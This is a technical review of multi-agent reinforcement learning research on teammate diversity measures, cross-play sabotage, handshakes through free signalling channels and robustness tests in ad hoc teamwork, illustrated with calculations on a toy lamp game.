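Measures based on best responses are meant to ignore differences that don't affect how a partner should play. In *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022) call two teammates superficially different if the same best response works for both. Their example is a set of teammates that take different paths to the same landmark. An agent trained with them learns to go to that landmark and fails when a new teammate heads for another.

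Their measure, BRDiv, starts from a table of scores. Cᵢⱼ is the score of teammate i when it plays with the best response to teammate j. The measure is

BRDiv = Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Cᵢᵢ − Cᵢⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Cᵢᵢ − Cⱼᵢ)

The first sum rewards teammates that do well with their own best responses. The other two reward a population when those best responses do badly with teammates other than their own.

Suppose four teammates each show a different colour and always work. A partner that always works is a best response to all of them, so every entry in the table is 10. The last two sums are zero, and BRDiv is 40. This is the correct result, since the colours don't raise the score.

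But a teammate can have more than one best response. A partner that works only after seeing red also earns 10 with the red teammate, so it is as good a response as one that always works. If each teammate has a partner that works only after seeing that teammate's colour, the entries on the diagonal are still 10, but the twelve others fall to 0. BRDiv rises to 40 + 120 + 120 = 280, the highest value possible with four teammates, although the teammates haven't changed. Training pushes towards this result, because Rahman and colleagues train both the teammates and the best responses to maximise BRDiv.

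Each teammate can instead show its own colour and work only if its partner has just shown the same colour, as policy B does with green. The best response to the red teammate then has to show red, so it earns nothing with the blue teammate. BRDiv is again 280. This time the teammates do need different responses, but only because of the colours.

Rahman and colleagues tested BRDiv in three games, in which two agents met at a corner, collected objects or prepared a dish. They compared it with TrajeDi at five values of γ, and with Any-Play, which rewards policies when a classifier can tell them apart. Four lamp colours would satisfy Any-Play completely. In the first two games, agents trained with BRDiv teammates did better with unfamiliar scripted partners. Across the populations from all the methods, the BRDiv value correlated with the trained agent's score at 0.77 in one of these games and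 0.80 in the other. BRDiv was less useful in the cooking game, where many scripted partners could do only part of the job.

The correlations are good evidence that BRDiv measures something useful when teammates differ in where they go or what they collect. None of the three games had a dedicated signalling channel, so the experiments don't show whether the relationship would hold in a game that has one.

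### Minimum coverage sets

*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* is about the responses an agent needs to play well with any teammate. A coverage set contains at least one best response to every possible teammate policy, and it is minimum if removing any member would leave some teammate without a best response. The minimum set has four members in a game where two players have to meet at one of four corners, and six in a game where they have to collect three objects together, one for each order of collection. The paper's method, L-BRDiv, found the whole set in three of four test games and four or five of the six orders in the object game.

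If players in the lamp game could observe nothing about each other, the minimum coverage set would have one member, a policy that always works. When lamps are visible, a partner for any of the four choosy teammates from the previous example has to show the right colour at the first step, before it has seen any lamp. No policy can be certain of doing that for two different colours, so four colours require at least four best responses, and n colours require at least n.

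This requirement makes the task look harder than it is. If losing one point were acceptable, a policy that copies the partner's last colour would cover all four teammates.

Copying fails if the teammate keeps its password hidden. Suppose a teammate always shows red, but works at each step only if its partner has just shown the next colour in a private sequence, which serves as the password. The partner earns 10 points only by showing the whole sequence correctly. Two teammates with different sequences behave identically until their sequences first differ, so no policy can earn 10 with both. The coverage set now needs at least 1,048,576 members, one for each possible sequence. An agent that doesn't know the sequence can only guess, and averages 2.5 points.

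Rahman and colleagues require test teammates to be feasible, meaning that at least one possible partner could do well with them. This rules out teammates that fail with every partner, but not teammates that require a password, since a partner that sends the right password earns all 10 points.

One could accept the large set as correct, because an agent that can't produce a given password will fail with a teammate that demands it. *Minimum Coverage Sets* similarly argues that sabotaging policies should stay in scope because real teammates might use them, but its experiments removed information about the teammate from agents' observations so that sabotage could not arise. Accepting the large set would mean that a developer with a free channel and room for eight training teammates had to choose them from more than a million passwords, almost none of which a future partner is likely to use.

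L-BRDiv counts teammates as different if each scores higher, by at least a small margin, with its own best response than with any other teammate's. Teammates can meet this requirement without refusing completely. A teammate that idles only at the first step after seeing the wrong colour, and works from then on, loses one point with the wrong partner, which is enough if the margin is below one point.

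### Leaving signals out of the calculation

An obvious fix is to calculate diversity from Work and Idle alone. The table shows how this affects two pairs of policies, A with the blue worker and A with B. ADAP's term runs from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical), and the Jensen–Shannon divergence runs the opposite way. The task-only ADAP values give equal weight to situations from each policy's self-play.

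| Measure | A and the blue worker | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| ADAP's term, all actions | 0 | 0 |
| ADAP's term, Work and Idle only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, all actions | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, Work and Idle only | 0 | 0 |
| Self-play minus cross-play | 0 | 10 |

The repair works for the red and blue workers under both statistical measures. For A and B, it works fully only when the measure compares the Work and Idle sequences each policy produces in self-play. Under ADAP's term, they still differ, because it compares how both policies would act in the same situation, and B idles when it sees the red lamps from A's games. To treat A and B as the same, the comparison has to leave colours out of the situations as well as the actions.

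*Open-Ended Diverse Solution Discovery with Regulated Behavior Patterns for Cross-Domain Adaptation* (2022) is a partial precedent. It trains a model of each earlier policy to predict the action taken between two states, after a filter has removed part of each state. A new policy earns a bonus for actions to which these models assign low probability. But the filter leaves the actions intact. In the lamp game, a model trained on a red worker would assign low probability to lighting a blue lamp, so a blue worker would still earn the bonus.

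Leaving signals out of the measure also requires someone to know that they are unnecessary. In the variant of the lamp game where only one player knows whether Work or Idle earns the point, suppose one team uses green for Work and red for Idle, and another team does the reverse. Both teams earn 10 points and choose Work equally often, so a measure based only on task actions would miss the difference in their conventions. Yet if they swapped partners, the uninformed player would be wrong at every step and the score would be 0.

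Leaving out the colours does not change reward-based measures, because their formulas contain only scores. A scores 0 with B because B saw a red lamp and idled, and the score stays 0 whether or not anyone records the lamp. Nor does recording the lamp affect any entry in the BRDiv table or any best response in a coverage set. Changing the scores would require changing what the agents can see or how much reward they lose by signalling.

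A developer could combine the two approaches and count agents as different only if they score badly together and differ in their task actions during self-play. A and B would then count as the same, because both always work. But agents could easily pass this test in games like Overcooked and Blind Bandits, which leave them free choices within the task. A cook could use a free signal to recognise strangers and refuse to help them, and take a different route to the stove. It would then count as different, even though it divides the work as the other cooks do.

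## What free signals do to measures of robustness

An agent's robustness score depends on which unfamiliar partners the tester allows. For an agent π and a partner b, there are three usual choices:

- average cross-play: the average of J(π, b) over a pool of test partners
- worst partner: the lowest J(π, b) over all possible partners
- worst reasonable partner: the lowest J(π, b) over partners that meet some standard of good faith

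A free channel can raise or lower average cross-play scores without changing how the agents do the task. It also makes a reasonable partner harder to define. The lamp-game results below are the author's own calculations.

### The average depends on the pool

Suppose a test pool for the lamp game has ten members. Five always work, and five are copies of policy B, which works only after seeing green. Policy A, the worker that always shows red, scores 10 with each of the five workers and 0 with each copy of B, so it averages 5. A worker that shows green averages 10, so it looks twice as robust as A even though both do the task in exactly the same way.

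The error can also make an agent look more robust than it is. If every agent in the pool happens to show green and work, B averages 10 even though it would refuse to work with A.

A pool of test partners can give a misleading measure of robustness even without free signals. Lauffer and colleagues trained Overcooked agents by self-play with extra randomness. In two of the kitchens, separate runs tended to converge on the same strategy, so agents from different runs did well together. These agents often scored close to zero when paired with agents trained by other methods.

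### Why the worst partner is uninformative

Rating an agent by its score with the worst possible partner avoids having to choose a pool of test partners. But in the lamp game the worst partner always idles, and every agent scores 0 with it, so an agent that always works gets the same rating as one that never works.

Searching for a worst case makes more sense when one player's gain is the other's loss, because an opponent that exploits a weakness is playing well. In a cooperative game, the partner can lower the score just by refusing to take part, which reveals nothing about the agent under test.

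Lauffer and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a victim agent has two moves and an adversary has three. Two of the adversary's moves each suit one of the victim's. The third takes a point from both players whatever the victim does, so an adversary that minimizes the score always picks it, and the victim can learn nothing useful from the loss.

Wang and colleagues compared seven training methods, including one of this kind, which creates partners solely to lower the current agent's score. They measured each agent's lowest score with any of 9 to 13 test partners, as a fraction of roughly the best score possible with that partner. In a foraging game and an Overcooked kitchen where players depend on each other, agents trained with this method scored 0.15 and 0.16, the lowest of the seven. In a kitchen where each cook can make dishes alone, they scored 0.64, the highest. Training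 with hostile partners can be useful if the agent can still get something done without their help.

### Requiring a best response

Lauffer and colleagues want to keep the search for weaknesses but exclude self-sabotage, by which they mean irrational behaviour that a training objective encourages. They require an adversary to be a best response to at least one possible partner. An adversary's policy π is allowed if there is some partner π′ for which

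J(π, π′) ≥ J(ρ, π′) for every policy ρ

In their example, this requirement rules out the move that always loses a point, since another move is better whatever the victim does. The adversary can still choose the move that suits whichever option the victim chooses less often. The victim's only stable strategy is to choose its two moves equally often, which guarantees it an average of 0.5 against any partner that meets the requirement.

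This requirement is difficult to build directly into a training objective, so Rational Policy Gradient gives each adversary a separate training partner called a manipulator. The adversary is trained only to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator is trained toward the hostile goal, such as a low score between the adversary and the victim, but it can pursue that goal only by changing what the adversary learns.

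At each update, the algorithm simulates one or more learning steps for the adversary and lets the updated adversary play with the victim. It then adjusts the manipulator's behaviour so that the adversary's next learning steps will lead to a lower score. The algorithm discards the manipulator after training.

An adversary that has only played with its manipulator may behave erratically with anyone else. The manipulator could exploit this by keeping the adversary's experience narrow. Lauffer and colleagues therefore add partner-play regularisation, which has the adversary spend a small part of its training cooperating with the agents it will later face. They weighted this part at 0.1 in Overcooked and Hanabi, 0.15 in the coin-collecting game STORM, and zero in their matrix games.

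### Results in Cramped Room and STORM

The same method can train a diverse population by using manipulators to steer the agents towards low scores when they play with each other. In Cramped Room, an Overcooked kitchen, Lauffer and colleagues compared it with ordinary cross-play minimisation and with CoMeDi, which adds mixed-play.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
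| Cross-play minimisation | 240 | 1.25 |
| Cross-play minimisation with Rational Policy Gradient | 240 | 240 |

When paired with strangers, agents from the first two methods blocked the plate dispenser so their partners couldn't finish a dish. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that the low cross-play scores reflect this sabotage and that the kitchen has very little genuine diversity.

Another of their experiments complicates that conclusion. They used Rational Policy Gradient to find a bad partner for a fixed self-play agent in the same kitchen. The agent scored 240 in self-play but only 4.6 with this partner. The agent expected both cooks to move around each other clockwise, but the new partner moved anticlockwise. That is a real difference in convention, even if a more flexible cook could easily step aside.

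The cross-play score of 240 doesn't show how much the best-response requirement achieved by itself, because partner-play also directly rewarded these agents for cooperating with each other. Lauffer and colleagues report that higher partner-play weights favour robustness over diversity.

The game STORM gives clearer evidence of diversity without sabotage. Two players collect red and green coins and score when they meet and the game draws coins of the same colour from their collections. The manipulators led one agent to collect red coins and the other green, which lowered their cross-play score. But when the agents met, they noticed the mismatch and changed colour, so they still scored some points. CoMeDi's cross-play score fell to zero. When the researchers added a square that took points from both players whenever either stood on it, CoMeDi agents deliberately stood on it when paired with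 strangers, while agents trained with the new method avoided it.

### How agents held up under attack

Lauffer and colleagues also attacked fixed agents in a version of STORM where players can't see each other's position. The plain attack searches for the partner with the lowest score. The best-response attack does the same but uses a manipulator to keep the partner rational. The regret attack also uses a manipulator, but searches for a partner that the victim does badly with and another trained agent does well with.

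| Victim's training | Score in training | Plain attack | Best-response attack | Regret attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with manipulators | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Regret-based training | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Regret-based training with manipulators | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Cross-play minimisation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
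| Cross-play minimisation with manipulators | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

The plain attack reduced every victim's score to zero by collecting no coins, so it can't distinguish a good agent from a bad one. The regret attack does distinguish them, since it found partners that the self-play agent could hardly work with, while agents trained on regret with manipulators still scored 0.84.

The best-response attack missed the self-play agent's weakness almost completely. It seeks the lowest score under the same requirement as the regret attack, so in principle it should have found a partner at least as bad. A high score under attack may therefore mean only that the search failed. Lauffer and colleagues say that the best-response attack finds weaknesses inconsistently.

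### Sabotage without recognition

Lauffer and colleagues show that sabotage doesn't always need a handshake. In their example, one player chooses a row and the other a column, at the same time and only once. Both receive the same payoff:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose an earlier pair has settled on bottom and right. A new pair could choose top and left, which scores 1 in self-play and 0 in cross-play. If it chooses top and middle instead, its self-play score falls to 0.9 and its cross-play score, averaged over both assignments of roles, falls to −0.5. Cross-play minimisation with weight α assigns a value of 0.9 + 0.5α to top and middle and 1 to top and left. It therefore favours middle whenever α exceeds 0.2, even though left scores higher than middle whatever the partner does.

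The column player plays middle with every partner, so it hasn't recognised anyone. It gives up a little reward with its own kind to do more damage to strangers. The best-response requirement rules this out, because middle is never a best response.

Mixed-play offers no protection in this game, because mixed-play's first phase lasts at least one step and a one-step game ends before the second phase can begin. Sarkar and colleagues left mixed-play out of Blind Bandits because handshakes are impossible there. This example weakens that reason, since a game that rules out handshakes can still allow sabotage.

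Lauffer and colleagues argue that no amount of confusion about the partner's identity can solve the problem. They are right about confusion, but mixed-play also puts extra weight on scoring well with one's own kind. If the matrix game lasts ten rounds, each pair repeats its choice, and α is 0.5, left is better than middle when the mixed-play weight β is above about 3.33. Middle is still better at the β of 1 that Sarkar and colleagues suggest.

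The matrix game may not explain CoMeDi's failure in Cramped Room, though. Those agents cooked well with agents like themselves but blocked the dispenser with unfamiliar partners, which looks like a response to something the partner did.

### The best-response requirement in the lamp game

None of Lauffer and colleagues' games had a free signalling channel, so the lamp game is a useful test of their definition. The definition fails even without the lamps, because every policy scores 0 with a partner that always idles. Every policy, including one that always idles, is therefore a best response to that partner, so the requirement excludes no policies.

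The algorithm is probably stricter than the definition. A manipulator that always idles gives its adversary no reward to learn from, so the manipulator can't teach the adversary to idle. But Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that their algorithm always leads to rational policies.

One repair is to require that a reasonable partner can also earn the full 10 points with someone. This excludes the permanent idler but, like the feasibility rule of Rahman and colleagues, still admits B. B is a best response to a partner that always shows green and works. Because that partner never shows red, B remains a best response whatever it does after a red lamp. As Wang and colleagues point out, an agent can be a best response to one partner and still sabotage situations that this partner never reaches.

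Requiring a partner to respond sensibly to every signal does not rule out B's behavior if work carries a small penalty. Without the penalty, B's refusal to work after a red lamp looks unreasonable, because idling never earns more than working at any single step of the lamp game. But suppose the team loses 0.1 points for each player who works, and B's training partner works after showing green and idles after showing red. B learns that red means "I will idle", so it does best to idle too, because working would lose 0.1 points for nothing. B earns 8 points with a copy of itself and −1 with A, which keeps working alone.

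Partner-play might correct this. If B spends part of its training with A, it learns that at least one partner shows red and works. Let ε be the weight on partner-play, c the cost of working and r the share of steps on which the manipulator shows red and idles. For an agent that sees only the current lamp, idling after red is better if

(1 − ε) r c > ε (1 − c)

With a cost of 0.1 and the partner-play weight of 0.1 used in Overcooked, no manipulator can make idling better. At a weight of 0.05, within the range Lauffer and colleagues recommend for finding diverse agents, the manipulator succeeds if it shows red and idles on about half the steps. If the cost rises to 0.2, it can also succeed at a weight of 0.1.

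Partner-play also prepares an agent only for the partners it trains with. Practice with A would teach B to accept partners with red lamps, but B might still refuse to work with a partner that has a blue lamp.

### How much any agent can guarantee

The score depends heavily on the standard. For each standard, the table gives the harshest partner it allows and the highest average score any agent could guarantee with every allowed partner, again assuming that working is free.

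| Standard for a reasonable partner | Harshest partner allowed | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None | always idles | 0 |
| Best response to some partner | always idles | 0 |
| Can earn 10 with some partner | requires a secret colour sequence and quits after one mistake | 0.33 |
| Can earn every remaining point from any situation | requires a secret colour sequence but forgives mistakes | 2.5 |
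| Can earn 10 with some partner, in a game without lamps | works as long as its partner does | 10 |

As before, an agent that guesses the sequence earns 2.5 points on average if its partner keeps playing after mistakes. If the partner quits after a mistake, the agent earns the first point with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/16, and so on, for an average total of about a third of a point.

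An agent can guarantee these scores only by always working and choosing its colours at random. A works just as reliably, but its guarantee is 0 because some sequences never include red. By this measure, the most robust agent in the lamp game is therefore one that chooses its colours at random.

Forgiving partners correspond roughly to the standard Wang and colleagues set for training partners in ROTATE, and they raise the guarantee from 0.33 to 2.5. The remaining 7.5 points depend on knowing an arbitrary sequence.

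### Can an adaptive agent learn the password?

A worst-case measure may be too pessimistic if the agent can learn during the game. Suppose a partner works only after seeing one fixed colour and gives no hint about which one. An agent that always works can try the four colours in turn and keep the one that earns a point. It fails zero, one, two or three times with equal probability, so it averages 1.5 failures and a score of 8.5. A test that stopped after the first step would badly underrate this agent.

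A password that changes takes longer to learn. If the partner requires a repeating cycle of colours, each drawn at random, and the agent knows the cycle's length but not its colours, the agent has to search for the colour at each position separately.

| Length of the cycle | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 2.5 |

With a cycle of ten, the game ends before any position repeats, so nothing the agent learns can help it. It scores 2.5 points, the same as an agent that guesses.

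*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) takes a more general approach to adaptation. Its method groups training partners by strategy and, during play, keeps updating its estimate of which group the current partner resembles, so it can follow a partner that changes strategy partway through. With an unfamiliar partner, the method's guarantee is relative to the best response to the closest strategy seen in training. That works well if partners resemble those in training, but there may be no training strategy close enough to a secret sequence to be useful. For example, knowing how to respond to a partner that requires green doesn't help much with a partner that could require any colour next.

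### Partners that are hard but possible to work with

Wang and colleagues define sabotage by the training objective because behaviour alone can't reveal it. Their example is a robot chef that stops for the rest of the game whenever its partner comes too close. It might have learned this for safety, or because stopping lowers a stranger's score.

In the experiments, ROTATE had the best worst-case score in five of six tasks. In the Overcooked kitchen Coordination Ring, for instance, it scored 0.42 with its least compatible test partner, compared with 0.28 for CoMeDi. This is good evidence that ROTATE is robust to the partners tested, which included scripted agents and agents trained by other methods. But the worst score among about ten partners could be much higher than the worst among all reasonable partners.

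They also tested ROTATE's partners for handshakes by replacing more and more of the actions of each partner's usual teammate with random ones. They expected a handshake to make the score drop suddenly at some level of noise, but found only gradual declines.

This test would probably miss the handshakes in the lamp game. With 10% random actions, the average score falls from 10 to 9.5 for two unconditional workers and from 10 to about 9.1 for two copies of B. For policy C, which uses idling at the first step as a handshake, it falls from 9 to about 8.1. No score drops suddenly, because random actions only occasionally spoil a short handshake. Wang and colleagues also grouped the partners' behaviour in one kitchen and watched games from each group. They saw seven recognisable ways of sharing the work and no blocking or hoarding, which is more convincing evidence for that kitchen.

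Another way to keep partners reasonable is to limit the search to behaviour that resembles known cooperation. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) first train a model on games between simulated partners to turn a short list of numbers into a partner's behaviour. They then freeze the model, and an adversary searches for the numbers that produce the most difficult partner for the agent in training. Because the model is frozen, the adversary can't invent a new kind of sabotage.

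Freezing the model isn't enough if the adversary looks for the lowest score. In one kitchen, it kept choosing poor partners, including one that stood in a corner. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore use regret, the partner's self-play score minus its score with the agent. A partner that never cooks scores zero on both, so its regret is zero and the adversary gains nothing by choosing it.

In tests with 40 people, the method did about as well as the best earlier method in the simpler of two Overcooked kitchens. It scored 38% higher in the other, where players could make soup from different ingredients.

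In the lamp game, regret alone would favour B, which scores 10 in self-play and 0 with A. Whether the frozen model can produce a partner like B depends on its training data. If the data came only from partners that always work and show different colours, the model would be unlikely to produce one that refuses red. If the data included games between A and B, the model could learn to imitate B's refusal, and regret would lead the adversary to select it. Chaudhary and colleagues claim that their model, by design, can't produce handshakes, but this is true only if the original partners didn't use them. Their Overcooked partners came from a method that rewards varied actions and doesn't penalise cross-play, so those partners had no incentive to refuse strangers.

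### Irrelevant messages can change what an agent learns

The free signals discussed so far mattered because a partner responded to them, but free signals can also affect an agent whose task has nothing to do with them. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) added a message to what a learning agent observes at each step. The message depended only on the current state of the task. It couldn't hide other observations, change the reward or change how the task responded to the agent's actions, and the sender couldn't see those actions.

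Lu and colleagues trained senders to help or hinder agents in simple control tasks and a small video game. Agents that received hostile messages learned far less well than those that received random or blank ones, while helpful messages sped up learning. In another experiment, the sender influenced an agent during training so that later messages could steer its behaviour towards a goal the sender chose.

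This is possible because the agent's neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so what it learns in one can interfere with what it learned in another. Lu and colleagues prove that the messages have no effect on an agent that stores a separate rule for each combination of state and message, provided it starts out treating all messages alike. They also prove that any learner guaranteed to find the best policy will still find it eventually, though the messages may slow it down.

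An agent that scores well on a robustness test with blank or familiar messages may still score poorly with other messages. A network can respond to a signal, such as a lamp, even if no partner ever gave it a reason to. Lu and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the task to filter out information that an adversary could control. They warn that such information can be hard to identify automatically, because a message that depends on the state still carries information about the task.

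## Removing or scrambling unnecessary signals

Sarkar and colleagues suggest that designers either remove free signals that a task doesn't need or penalize some more than others. Removal is more direct, since policy B can't refuse to work with a partner that shows red if nobody has a lamp. The lamp-game numbers below are again calculations, not results from trained agents.

To remove unnecessary signals, a designer has to list everything an agent can do that its partner can observe, work out which of these the task needs, and remove or hide the rest. Even in the lamp game, this list includes more than the lamps. Without them, players who see each other's choices can still recognise their own kind by idling at the first step, as policy C does. Removing the lamps still helps, because this handshake loses a point and a large enough mixed-play weight makes it unprofitable.

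Suppose the designer hides the choices too, but still shows the score after each step. Agents can then use the score to recognize their own kind. At step 1, the player in the first seat works and the one in the second idles. At step 2, they swap. If a player works and the team scores nothing, its partner must have idled, as one of its own kind would. If the team scores, the partner is a stranger such as A, and the player idles for the rest of the game. Two such agents earn 8 points together, but one paired with A earns only 1. To prevent this, the designer would also have to hide the score until the end of the game.

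### Three games without a free channel

Hanabi limits communication by making hints scarce. The team starts with eight tokens, uses one for each hint, and gets one back when a player discards a card or completes a coloured stack. Bard and colleagues calculate that two players can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell each other the colour and number of every card they need to play. Using a hint as a greeting leaves one fewer for the cards, so Bard and colleagues say this design rules out cheap talk.

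They also point out that players see every move and can draw conclusions from it. If a player says that one of its partner's cards is red, the partner may infer that the card is playable, because there is otherwise little reason to mention it. The Hanabi agents that Cui and colleagues trained to fail with strangers recognised agents like themselves through ordinary moves, and still averaged almost 24 points out of 25 in self-play. Scarce hints make a handshake more harmful to the score, but evidently not harmful enough to prevent it.

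Blind Bandits goes further and rules out handshakes, because the players never see each other's moves. But this also means a player can't tell when its partner is following the other convention, so it can't switch to match.

Lauffer and colleagues hid the players' positions from each other in one version of STORM, the coin-collecting game, so that agents couldn't learn to react to their partners. This removed handshakes, but it also stopped agents from changing coin colour to suit a partner, as some did in the ordinary version. Cross-play minimisation still produced agents that scored nothing, so hiding positions didn't prevent sabotage that works without recognising the partner.

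### Testing whether a channel matters

A designer can measure whether agents use a channel. Lowe and colleagues distinguish two requirements for communication. In positive signalling, an agent's messages depend on what it has observed or on what it does. In positive listening, a message changes what the other agent does.

A common measure of signalling is speaker consistency, which is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

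SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

Here p(a, m) is the share of games in which the agent sends message m and then takes action a. The result is 0 if the message and action are independent.

For listening, Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication. It uses the same formula, except that a is now the partner's action. The tester keeps the situation fixed, shows the partner each possible message in turn, and records how the probabilities of its actions change. The joint probability for that situation is

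p(a, m) = π₁(a | o, m) × π₂(m | o′)

where π₁ is the listener's policy, π₂ is the sender's, and o and o′ are what each of them observes. The tester averages the result over many situations. Working through one situation at a time matters, because the same message may call for one action in one game and the opposite action in another. The two effects could cancel if the tester pooled the games first.

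Speaker consistency and influence on the partner can disagree. In the matrix games where Lowe and colleagues found messages that had no effect, speaker consistency was 0.202 for the smallest games, but changing a message had almost no influence on the partner in 89% of those games and 99.9% of the largest. When they replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, so that it couldn't help, speaker consistency was still 0.198. It fell to 0.028 when they used separate neural networks for messages and actions. A shared network had grouped situations by the action they called for, and its messages followed the same grouping by accident.

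Policy B has the opposite problem. It listens closely to the lamps, but two copies of B always show green and always work. Because neither the signal nor the action varies, speaker consistency is 0. Causal influence is also 0, because the formula weights each message by how often the sender uses it, and B never sends red, blue or yellow. Lowe and colleagues list causal influence as both necessary and sufficient for positive listening, and the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) repeats this. B is an exception to the necessity claim if the tester takes the message probabilities from self-play.

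The fix is to show B colours that its own kind never uses. If the tester shows all four colours equally often, B works after green and idles after the other three. The colour's causal influence on B's action is then 0.81 bits, compared with 0 for A. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) offers a simpler measure, the number of other messages that would have changed the listener's action. For B after a green lamp, that number is three.

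Even this test can miss a saboteur that tolerates a single colour other than green. Policy E always shows green, works at the first step, and afterwards works unless its partner's last two colours were both something other than green. A tester who changes one lamp at a time in a game between two copies of E will see no reaction. Trying every sequence of colours would catch it, but each player has 1,048,576 possible sequences.

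Comparing scores with and without the channel is easier, though the result depends on how the tester removes the messages. Lowe and colleagues warn against silencing a channel after training. Neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs, so a blank message may lower the score even if the messages were never useful. They recommend training one set of agents with the channel and another without it. In the lamp game, both sets could reach 10 in self-play, which would show that the task doesn't need the lamps. The designer would also have to compare cross-play scores to find out whether the lamps serve as a badge.

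Shuffled messages are still familiar to the agents, but shuffling can fail to detect that B responds to them. If the tester swaps recorded lamps between games of self-play, another green lamp replaces every green one and the score stays at 10. If the tester instead draws each colour at random, each copy of B sees green a quarter of the time. Both copies then work at the same time on only one step in sixteen, and the score drops to about 0.63. Agents that used their lamps to share useful information would also lose points, so the tester can tell from the drop that B responds to the lamps, but not what it uses them for.

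### Scrambling signals during training

Designers can't always remove a channel, because the agents may need it for something else or the interface may be fixed. They can instead scramble it during training so that agents learn not to rely on particular signals.

Cope and Schoots tested this with a game for a teacher and a student. Both see three items one after another, and the teacher sends one of five symbols with each. Then only the teacher sees one of the items again and sends a final symbol, and the student has to say which item it was. In principle two strangers can succeed, because they can set up a code during the first part of the game.

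Agents trained in the ordinary way did not use that chance. Six agents trained separately scored perfectly with copies of themselves but averaged 0.39 with one another, close to the one in three they would get by guessing. Each had learned a fixed code and ignored the lesson at the start.

Cope and Schoots then tried channel permutation, which relabels the five symbols at random at the start of each game and keeps the new labels until the end. Accuracy with strangers rose to 0.96. Random relabelling makes a single message useless, as argued earlier, but here the student sees the symbols in use before it has to interpret one. Separate runs could still have disagreed about what a repeated symbol meant, as the players with two levers did, but in this game they nearly always took it to mean the same item again.

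The other method, message mutation, gives each message a fixed probability of being replaced by a random one. Agents trained with a probability of 0.3 scored 0.98 with strangers, although this result comes from only three agents. At a probability of 1, the teacher's choices no longer affected the lesson, so it never learned to build a clear code and accuracy was only 0.49.

Permutation took longer to train and needed more tuning. Mutation needed extra training signals that rewarded agents for following the code set up in the lesson, so the designer had to know where in the game the lesson took place. Cope and Schoots warn that either method may be hard to apply to an arbitrary channel.

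Neither experiment included agents with a reason to reject strangers, but the effect on B is easy to calculate. The table assumes that the program scrambles each player's lamps independently. Two copies of A score 10 in every row.

| Treatment of the lamps | Two copies of B | B with A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 |
| Each lamp has a 30% chance of becoming a random colour | 6.01 | 0.75 |
| One random relabelling lasts the whole game | 0.63 | 2.5 |
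| Every lamp becomes a random colour | 0.63 | 2.5 |

If the relabelling lasts the whole game, B does better with A than with a copy of itself, so cross-play minimisation doesn't favour it. But players can still tell a repeated colour from a new one. Suppose policy F changes colour at every step. It works at the first step, and after that only if its partner has also just changed colour. Two copies of F earn 10 points, but F earns 1 with A, which always shows red.

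Mixed-play doesn't remove F, for the same reason that it doesn't remove B. With the cross-play weight α at 1, F's loss is 9 lower than a copy of A's at every mixed-play weight β. To stop F, the program would have to scramble the colours again at every step. The lamps would then carry no information, which amounts to removing them while keeping the inputs familiar.

Occasional mutation works differently, because it penalises a handshake that would otherwise be free. At a mutation probability of 0.3, two copies of B often fail to recognise each other and lose about four points. With the suggested weights of α = 0.5 and β = 1, B has a loss of −8.33 and a copy of A has a loss of −9.5, so training would favour the copy of A.

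Policy E gets around the noise by tolerating mistakes. Two copies of E see two wrong colours in a row only about 5% of the time, so they earn 9.11 points together, compared with 2.30 when E plays with A. They also earn 3.93 in mixed-play. At the same weights, E's loss is −11.89, well below that of a copy of A, and β would have to exceed about 5.2 to close the gap. Agents lose more points to a handshake when the channel is noisy, but they can recover some of them by repeating the signal and waiting for more evidence.

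### Any free choice can become a signal

Removing the obvious channel may not be enough, because agents can signal with any choice that makes no difference to the task. Suppose the lamp game lasted twelve steps, with the score still capped at 10 and the lamps removed. Two steps would then be spare, so Policy C could idle at the first step as a handshake and still get full marks in self-play. It couldn't idle at every step without losing points, though, so mixed-play would still penalise it for giving up on its partner.

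A choice of route can be a more serious problem. If a cook in Overcooked can reach the stove by two routes of equal length, it can choose between them on every trip without losing time. Its choice can then carry a signal, much as a lamp's colour can, with a delay of one trip. A designer could block one route, but cooks could also signal through where they put down a plate or which of two identical onions they pick up. The plate's new position would be visible even if the cooks couldn't see each other.

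Designers therefore can't be sure they have found every channel. Agents may miss channels too, as Lo and colleagues showed with a maze that has phone booths. A sender and a receiver are in separate rooms, and only the sender knows which of two exits is correct. The receiver earns 1 for leaving by the correct exit and loses 0.5 for leaving by the wrong one. Messages get through only when both agents are standing in working booths.

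None of the standard training methods that Lo and colleagues tried got the agents to find the booth, so the receiver could only guess and averaged 0.25. One method rewarded agents for influencing each other with messages, but that reward doesn't help until a message reaches the other agent.

Lo and colleagues solved this by adding a reward for reaching places where the sender's action affects what the receiver observes. They measured the effect as

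I(A¹; O²) = H(A¹) + H(O²) − H(A¹, O²)

where A¹ is the sender's action, O² is the receiver's observation, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the action has no effect on the observation, I is 0. With this reward, the sender went to the booth by the shortest path. In a second stage of training, the agents developed a code and scored well above the level of guessing.

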